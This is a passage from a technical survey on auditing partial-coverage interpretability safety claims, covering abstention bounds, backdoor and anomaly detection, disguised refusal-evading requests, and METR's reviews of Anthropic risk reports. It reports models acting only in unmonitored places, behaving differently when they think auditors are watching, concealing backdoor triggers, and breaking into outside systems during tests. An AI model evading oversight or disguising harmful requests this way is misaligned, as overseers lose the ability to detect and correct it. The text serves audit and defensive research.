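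The average rate of harm is irrelevant against an adversary, because c, r and u all describe ordinary use. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every request and cause harm 100% of the time. Restricting the model to covered inputs would not stop an attacker either, since a selective risk of 0.1% still allows one error in a thousand. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it.

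A change in ordinary use can have the same effect. One of the paper's examples is a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19. A cluster of similar scans would be suspicious even if each one looked normal on its own.

### Where explanations fail

Abstentions tend to fall on particular kinds of input, even when no developer places them deliberately. If they fell at random, the unexplained inputs would resemble the covered ones, and u would probably be low whenever harm on covered inputs was rare.

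Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a prompt asking for an office macro that finds passwords and sends them out. Scrambled letters and random capitals disguised most of the words. The model refused, but almost all the attribution graph's nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal features that were active at the start of the reply.

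The output was safe, but the graph does not show why. The model may have recognised an attempt to steal passwords, in which case it would probably refuse the same request in other disguises. But a more fluent disguise might succeed if the model had only reacted to the strange spelling.

Ameisen and colleagues do not find the errors surprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text. They add that even a readable stand-in that matched the model perfectly on its training data might have learned a different function and could then be badly wrong on unusual inputs. A single prompt does not establish how often this happens. It is still worrying because people mostly disguise requests they expect a model to refuse, so attacks may be much more common among the unexplained inputs than in ordinary use.

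Research on sparse autoencoders also suggests that explanations fail systematically. An autoencoder's "dark matter" is the part of an activation that its features fail to reproduce. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this error is random. They took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and fitted linear functions that predict the error from the activation. Across autoencoders for three open models, these functions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, which includes direction as well as size. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

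A bigger autoencoder therefore reduces the error but leaves it concentrated in the same places. Because the error is predictable, researchers could use a linear function of the activation as a selector that takes little compute and abstains where the features are likely to miss much of the activation. They would still have to check that a large reconstruction error is associated with failed intervention tests.

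Engels and colleagues also studied the part of the error that a linear function does not predict. In the middle layers of two models, this part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features was similar. When they trained new autoencoders on it, the resulting features were harder to interpret. This part of the error also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

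According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet established why some of the error persists. For one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. According to the survey, this floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has measured and is not a proven limit.

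The survey also separates three quantities that researchers have all called dark matter.

| Quantity | Model | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% |
| Influence along paths in a graph | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 75% |

Nobody can convert one of these figures into another, and only the last is about coverage of inputs.

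A small unexplained share can have a large effect on behaviour. In an experiment the survey describes, researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this small part for the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. An explanation that captured 93% of the variance could therefore miss most of what determines the answer.

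### Unequal coverage

The consequences of abstention can also differ between groups of people. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a hybrid model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- If the defendant has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no.
- If the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is 24 to 30, predict yes.
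- If the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no.
- Otherwise, use the black box.

Under this list, nobody younger than 24 ever receives a readable decision.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. They trained 10,010 models with each of four methods, using data on defendants, incomes and employment. In several instances the gap came close to 1, meaning that one group nearly always received readable decisions and another almost never did. Gaps were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

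The gap was largely avoidable. Limiting it to 0.05 during training also reduced it substantially on new data, with only small changes in accuracy and the number of rules. However, equally accurate models still differed in which individuals they gave readable decisions. For an explanation of a language model, the groups might be speakers of different languages, and a single coverage figure would hide any gap between them.

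Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups among the inputs a classifier does answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets with misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung have often been treated with a chest tube. A classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

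Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the classifiers abstained more, but the worst-served group often gained little. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst-served group's accuracy fell, because within that group the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

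Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group if they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all of them. This training requires group labels. The selector for an explanation could also fail by giving high scores to wrong explanations of an unusual type of prompt. Researchers should therefore report selective risk and coverage for each type of prompt.

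### Guarantees for hostile inputs

Statistical theory offers some protection against changed or hostile inputs, under strong assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first substantial guarantees for a classifier that may abstain when its test inputs can come from anywhere. The guarantees hold even if an adversary who knows the classifier and the learning method chooses the inputs. Their algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

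1. Fit a classifier h to labelled training inputs.
2. Collect the test inputs, without labels, and search for a rival classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

This works because if h were wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true labelling function would be a rival of this kind, so the search could not have stopped.

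With n training inputs and n test inputs drawn from any two distributions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The classifier abstains on at most a share ε of inputs like the training data, and it accepts and mislabels at most a share 2ε of inputs like the test data, where

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε is about 13%, so the guarantee allows errors on 26% of test inputs. With a million of each, the guarantee allows errors on about 3%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this guarantee in general.

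The guarantee requires the true labelling function to stay the same and to belong to a known class with a limited VC dimension. The learner must also receive the test inputs before it decides where to abstain, because an adversary could find one error in a selector fixed in advance and repeat it. The guarantee counts errors as a share of all test inputs, the generalized risk of the previous section. If the classifier accepted only 3% of the hostile inputs, it could be wrong on every input it accepted and still meet a 3% limit.

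Coverage of hostile inputs has no guarantee of its own:

abstention on test inputs ≤ abstention on training inputs + distance between the distributions

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, in which case the classifier may abstain on everything.

For a mechanistic explanation, the labels would record whether the explanation passes intervention tests on each input. These labels stay fixed until someone changes the network or the tests. Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' learner, researchers can also obtain the missing labels by running intervention tests on logged inputs. But nobody knows a simple class of functions that describes where an explanation of a large model holds, so the formula gives no usable number for such an explanation.

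Later work has made such learning faster, but mainly in simple settings. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for several classes of functions when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. The researchers note that without such an assumption, learning even simple "and" statements is as hard as a problem that experts widely believe to be intractable.

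The bound on errors is also larger when explanations are imperfect. If no function in the class fits the data exactly, the bound includes the training error divided by the permitted rate of abstention on ordinary inputs. With a combined training error of 0.2% and a permitted rate of 5%, this term alone is 4%.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a loss to each abstention. If an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of 0.1, and an adversary changes a fifth of the test inputs, the average loss is at most 0.02 plus a term that shrinks with more data. The method does not require knowing which inputs the adversary changed.

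A chatbot must answer inputs one at a time, which is harder because the learner cannot inspect a whole batch first. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers an adversary who inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. If the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, the bound on errors and unnecessary abstentions over T inputs grows like d² · T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10, this exceeds T until the stream reaches about 100 million inputs. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the guarantees cover only restricted classes of functions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends a lower bound that grows with √T to classes of higher VC dimension, so a learner cannot avoid all errors and unnecessary abstentions.

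### Sampling and run-time flags

The simplest way to handle the unexplained inputs is to sample them at random, which directly estimates u. Most of the work is judging the outputs, which would take 50 hours for 1,000 outputs at three minutes each. Researchers can sample strange or suspicious inputs more heavily and correct the average with weights, as Asiaee did for intervention tests. Sampling works only for harms that a reviewer can recognise, and finding no harm in a sample is weak evidence that there are no rare triggers.

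Another option is to monitor the network while it runs and flag any output that seems to come from an unusual mechanism. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the monitor would have to detect that the reason is different.

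In principle, a monitor can do this without a full explanation of either mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cautions that the monitor still needs a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms, while current dictionary methods identify active features instead.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such monitors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names. The monitors learned from easy prompts with names from the first group, then had to flag the faulty rule on harder prompts with new names.

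The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B, but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may help when little is at stake, but need to improve before high-stakes use.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that anomaly detectors based on the estimated effects of interventions did not consistently beat those that used only activations. Judging inputs in batches worked better than judging them one at a time. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes much of the difference between the two models to how far apart the activations for normal and faulty prompts were.

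A newer method doesn't use activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs, the network is probably using the same mechanisms for both. If the correlation is weak, the method flags the new input.

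The main tests were on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models, including models trained to conceal the trigger in their activations. This is much stronger than the earlier results, though on different tasks. The evidence for adversarial and unfamiliar inputs is preliminary. The method also needs access to the weights and a set of trusted inputs, and each new input has to be run through every altered copy of the network.

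Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 10,000 is anomalous. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 anomalies and about 50,000 normal inputs. Reviewers would have to check more than 500 false alarms for each anomaly they found.

### Second methods and restricted use

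Researchers can also pass the unexplained inputs to a second method. Suppose the first explanation rules out harm on 95% of inputs at 0.1% risk, and a second rules it out on three fifths of the remainder at 1% risk. The bound on harm falls from 5.1% to about 2.1% (0.095% + 0.03% + 2%), where the 2% comes from the inputs that neither explanation covers. Because the researchers chose the second method after seeing where the first one failed, they should measure its risk on new data.

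The second method can be much simpler if the only question is whether a known concept is present in the activations, because a supervised classifier is often enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison on 500 concepts in which simple supervised detectors outperformed the features of sparse autoencoders. In another comparison, logistic regression did better on average even when labels were scarce or noisy. These detectors need labelled examples of the concept, so they will not find a problem that nobody has thought of, and they do not explain how the network uses the concept.

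The strictest option is to refuse every unexplained input. The system then produces no harmful answers on those inputs, and the bound falls to c·r, or 0.095% of all requests in the running example. This works only if the selector can decide before the network's answer reaches the user, which rules out a list that depends on swap results.

In the example, refusal would turn away 5% of ordinary requests, and possibly a far higher share from some groups than from others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that distributing rejections unevenly can itself do harm. For a system that works badly on darker-skinned faces, they would prefer more varied training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases no machine learning at all.

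## Reading a partial-coverage safety claim as an auditor

Auditors usually receive a coverage claim as a sentence or two from a party that benefits if they believe it. To decide what the claim supports, they have to find out which choices lie behind it. Seven questions bring out most of them:

1. What is the claim, and is it about one case, a rate or every case?
2. Which inputs did the researchers test, and where did those come from?
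3. Who set the threshold for abstaining, and on what data?
4. How high could the error rate be, given the sample size?
5. Which inputs are in the abstention region, and what does the network do on them?
6. How does coverage change in deployment and under attack?
7. What other evidence covers the remaining inputs?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a tight bound from the fourth question is worthless if the answer to the second shows that the researchers tested the wrong inputs.

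### A worked claim

Suppose a company says that a circuit makes its chatbot refuse dangerous requests. It tells an auditor, "Our circuit explains refusals on 80% of 500 prompts with 2% error." This example and its numbers are invented.

This is a rate claim about the mechanism behind the refusals. It does not show whether the chatbot refuses when it should. A circuit that reacts to the word "bomb" might explain nearly every refusal in the sample, while the chatbot still answers dangerous requests that avoid the word.

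The wording also suggests that the company collected prompts that the chatbot had refused. If so, the sample leaves out any dangerous requests that the chatbot answered, which matter most to a safety auditor. The auditor should also ask how varied the prompts are. Fifty rewordings of each of ten requests would make 500 prompts, but the effective sample size would be closer to ten than to 500.

At 80% coverage, the company asserts the explanation on 400 prompts, so a 2% error rate means the explanation failed on eight. If the company fixed the selector beforehand and the prompts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on selective risk is about 3.6%. If it tried 20 thresholds on these same prompts and kept the best, correcting for multiple thresholds raises the bound to about 4.9%. The auditor should also ask whether the circuit would change under other defensible analysis choices,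 which binomial bounds don't account for.

The company makes no claim about the other 100 prompts. The auditor should read them, or at least a random sample, and sort them by type. If 40 of the 500 prompts were in Portuguese and the selector rejected 35 of those, coverage in Portuguese is 12.5%, even though overall coverage is 80%.

Next, the auditor asks the company to run the frozen selector on 500 disguised requests, such as requests that are misspelt or framed as fiction. The selector accepts 275 of them, so coverage on disguised requests is 55%. Coverage in deployment therefore depends on how common such requests are.

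| Disguised share of requests | Coverage | Requests with no claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 55% | 45% |

An attacker who learns which disguises the selector rejects can use only those, and coverage of that attacker's requests is zero.

The 2% error rate doesn't carry over to disguised requests either, so the company has to run new intervention tests on the 275 covered ones. If six fail, the measured risk is 2.2% and the upper bound is about 4.3%. If 30 fail, the risk is 11%, and the selector can't be trusted on disguised requests at its current threshold.

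Suppose six fail and the company can also show that the explanation rules out harm wherever it is correct. With no evidence about the uncovered requests, the whole-population bound from the previous section is still about 23% for plain requests and 47% for disguised ones. If the chatbot safely refuses 300 new disguised requests that the selector rejects, the rate of harm on such requests is below about 1%, and the bound for disguised requests falls to about 2.8%, with joint confidence of at least 90%.

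Before the company runs any intervention tests on the disguised requests, an auditor who has confirmed the sampling and the frozen selector could sign this:

> "On 500 plainly worded prompts that the chatbot refused, a selector fixed in advance accepted 400, and the explanation failed intervention tests on eight of these (2%, one-sided 95% upper bound 3.6%). We make no claim about the other 100 prompts, the explanation's error rate on disguised requests (the selector accepted 55% of them), or whether the chatbot refuses everything it should."

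Two shorter sentences would overstate the evidence. "The circuit explains 98% of the chatbot's refusals" leaves out the abstentions; the explanation passed on 392 of the 500 prompts, or 78.4%. "With 95% confidence, the chatbot handles at least 96% of dangerous requests safely" is worse, because it presents a bound on the explanation's errors as a bound on the chatbot's behaviour. The sample may contain no dangerous requests that the chatbot answered, so it cannot support any such figure.

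### How abstention can be misused

The auditor must also consider that the company may have abstained for dishonest reasons. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review, which many will abandon. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender's caution looks responsible.

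Rabanser and colleagues prove that a model's owner can lower its confidence in any chosen region of inputs without changing its behaviour elsewhere. They also build a practical version of this manipulation that keeps the answers inside the region correct. Accuracy tests therefore miss it, as the results on four datasets show.

| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Error in the affected confidence band |
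|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income | Married, in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

The manipulation shows up in the calibration. The altered loan model was right about 94% of the targeted borrowers, even though its confidence in those answers was artificially low. Only about 2% of the data belonged to this group, so the average calibration error stayed small, and an auditor who looked only at the average could easily have accepted the model. The gap between confidence and accuracy is much clearer in the confidence band where the targeted borrowers fell, so auditors should check each band separately.

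Companies may not want to hand over their models for such a check. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company commits to one model, runs it on the auditor's reference inputs, and proves that the calibration error in every band is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per input for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for the age model. At that rate, 500 photographs would take about 46 hours, and language models are far larger.

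The check works only if the reference inputs include enough of the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed that group's inputs from the reference set. A failed check does not prove bad faith, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further.

An auditor can adapt the same check to mechanistic explanations when a system refuses every input that its selector rejects. The selector then determines who gets served, and someone could tune it to turn away a particular group. The auditor can run intervention tests on a random sample of the rejected inputs. Suppose the selector gives 50 sampled inputs an average score of 0.4, meaning a 40% chance that the explanation is correct, but the explanation passes on 45 of them. The scores are then far too low, and the company should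 have to explain why.

A company that only wants to look safe would withhold the explanation wherever it fails. Calibration checks would not expose this, because low scores on those inputs would be accurate. Selective risk would also be low, even though the abstention region might hold every dangerous case. The auditor can only find this out by breaking coverage down by input type and testing what the network does on the inputs the company left out.

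### METR's review of a misalignment claim

No auditor appears to have judged a claim in exactly this form for a leading AI model. The closest case is a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

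Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving signs. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because the absence of warning signs is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden them. In the fifth claim, Anthropic expects that a misbehaving model would try more than once, that some attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its systems, and that staff would detect at least one and respond.

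The coverage figure in this reasoning is the share of activity that Anthropic monitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors watch 80% of activity and catch half of the attempts they see. A model that makes five attempts at random has a 92% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.6⁵), but a model that acts only in unmonitored places has no chance of being caught. Mowshowitz notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

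Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. But they found the evidence insufficient, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

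Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers would therefore have formed too favourable a view, as they also do when a researcher publishes selective risk without describing the abstention region.

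Interpretability played little visible part in the outcome. None of the eight claims is that researchers understand a mechanism, and the reviewers relied mainly on what the models can do, which is mostly assessed with behavioural tests. Evidence about internal mechanisms may still have contributed to the alignment assessment behind one of the claims, but an outside reader cannot identify a circuit that the conclusion depends on and that has a stated coverage and error rate.

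The argument from limited capabilities also has a weakness. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in question, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate multi-week research projects, based on the trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgement seems reasonable, but it will need to be made again for every stronger model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic had already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

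An earlier review is a clearer example of an auditor accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations, but found that Anthropic's report did not support the claim. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". A company would make the same mistake if it counted abstentions as passes. In the worked claim, this would raise the number of passes from 392 to 492 out of 500, a success rate of 98.4%.

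Unexamined cases can also contain real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic noticed this set, which contained a fourth incident.

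Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The size of the search is reassuring, but we learn less about its sensitivity, because a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16.

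### Whether risk evidence can be audited yet

Cotra (2026), who helped write one of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too high-level to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside groups produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists with different incentives could join the discussion, and readers could judge whether the evaluators had done their job well.

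A coverage claim answers part of this complaint, because another team could rerun the tests and find that the error rate is 12% instead of 2%. But it does this only for a narrow question. Cotra thinks the field still lacks a shared picture of the risk and of how well companies manage it, and a precise figure about one circuit would not provide one.

An auditor with access to evidence may not be free to publish it. By November 2026, METR had much greater access to Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could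 not discuss. This is less than Cotra asks for, but readers at least know where the gaps are. The greater access also coincided with a more critical finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

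Others object to the auditors' position rather than to the evidence. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No", citing social ties between METR and AI companies, a staff of about 35, free use of the companies' models for research, and the lack of any authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Several of these points are strong. METR acknowledges the social ties, and Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR's reviews contain findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publish, so they are still informative despite the lack of independence. In one respect, published evidence would matter more than independence, because readers could check the reasoning of an auditor they did not trust.

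No standard defines a rigorous audit of an AI company, according to Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). The experts interviewed disagree even about what access auditors need. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors can do nothing with a million documents unless they can also talk to the staff. But he and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, fear that auditors who work alongside staff will lose their impartiality.

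The article also reports that researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously with employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but a model that recognises an auditor could also process the auditor's prompts differently, so the measured coverage and error rate would not hold for ordinary users. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it does not expect to be observed. For a coverage claim, this would mean running the selector and the intervention tests on logged requests from real use as well as on the auditor's own prompts.

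### Applicability domains and operational design domains

Other fields have long required a statement of where a claim applies. Toxicologists use statistical models to predict from a chemical's structure whether it is harmful. In 2004, the OECD adopted five principles for judging such models for regulatory use. Under these principles, a model should have a defined effect to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of how well it fits and predicts, and a mechanistic interpretation "if possible".

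The applicability domain is the range of chemicals and effects for which the model predicts with a given reliability. One common way to draw its boundary is leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from those in the training data:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the new chemical's properties, such as its weight and solubility, and X contains the same properties for all the training chemicals. Modellers often treat a chemical as outside the domain if its leverage h exceeds three times the average, or 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training chemicals. With five coefficients and 100 training chemicals, the limit is 0.15.

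A prediction outside the domain may still be right, but a regulator has less reason to rely on it. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company can use a prediction instead of a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's domain, among other conditions. Otherwise the company needs other evidence, possibly from the test itself.

Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It may specify types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. The standard levels of automation, defined by the engineering body SAE International, determine what must happen when those conditions no longer hold. A level 3 system asks a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, for example by pulling over when snow begins to fall.

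A mechanistic explanation is closer to the toxicity model. A chemical outside the model's domain may still be poisonous, and a chatbot still answers requests that its explanation does not cover. Toxicologists demand other evidence in such cases, and an auditor can do the same. The vehicle standard is stricter because it requires the system itself to change what it does at the boundary. A chatbot would meet that standard only if it refused the uncovered requests or passed them to a person.

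Both comparisons fail when it comes to drawing the boundary. A car can detect snow, and chemists have some agreement about which properties to measure, though even they find pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different effects. Nobody has an agreed list of properties for judging how similar two prompts are with respect to a circuit. Swapping one word for a synonym can change which features are active, so a prompt that looks close to the tested ones may still be outside the region where the explanation holds.

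The two practices also don't have to assume an opponent, but an auditor of a chatbot does, because people rewrite dangerous requests until the chatbot answers them. The auditor therefore needs a second coverage figure, measured on requests from people trying to get past the system.
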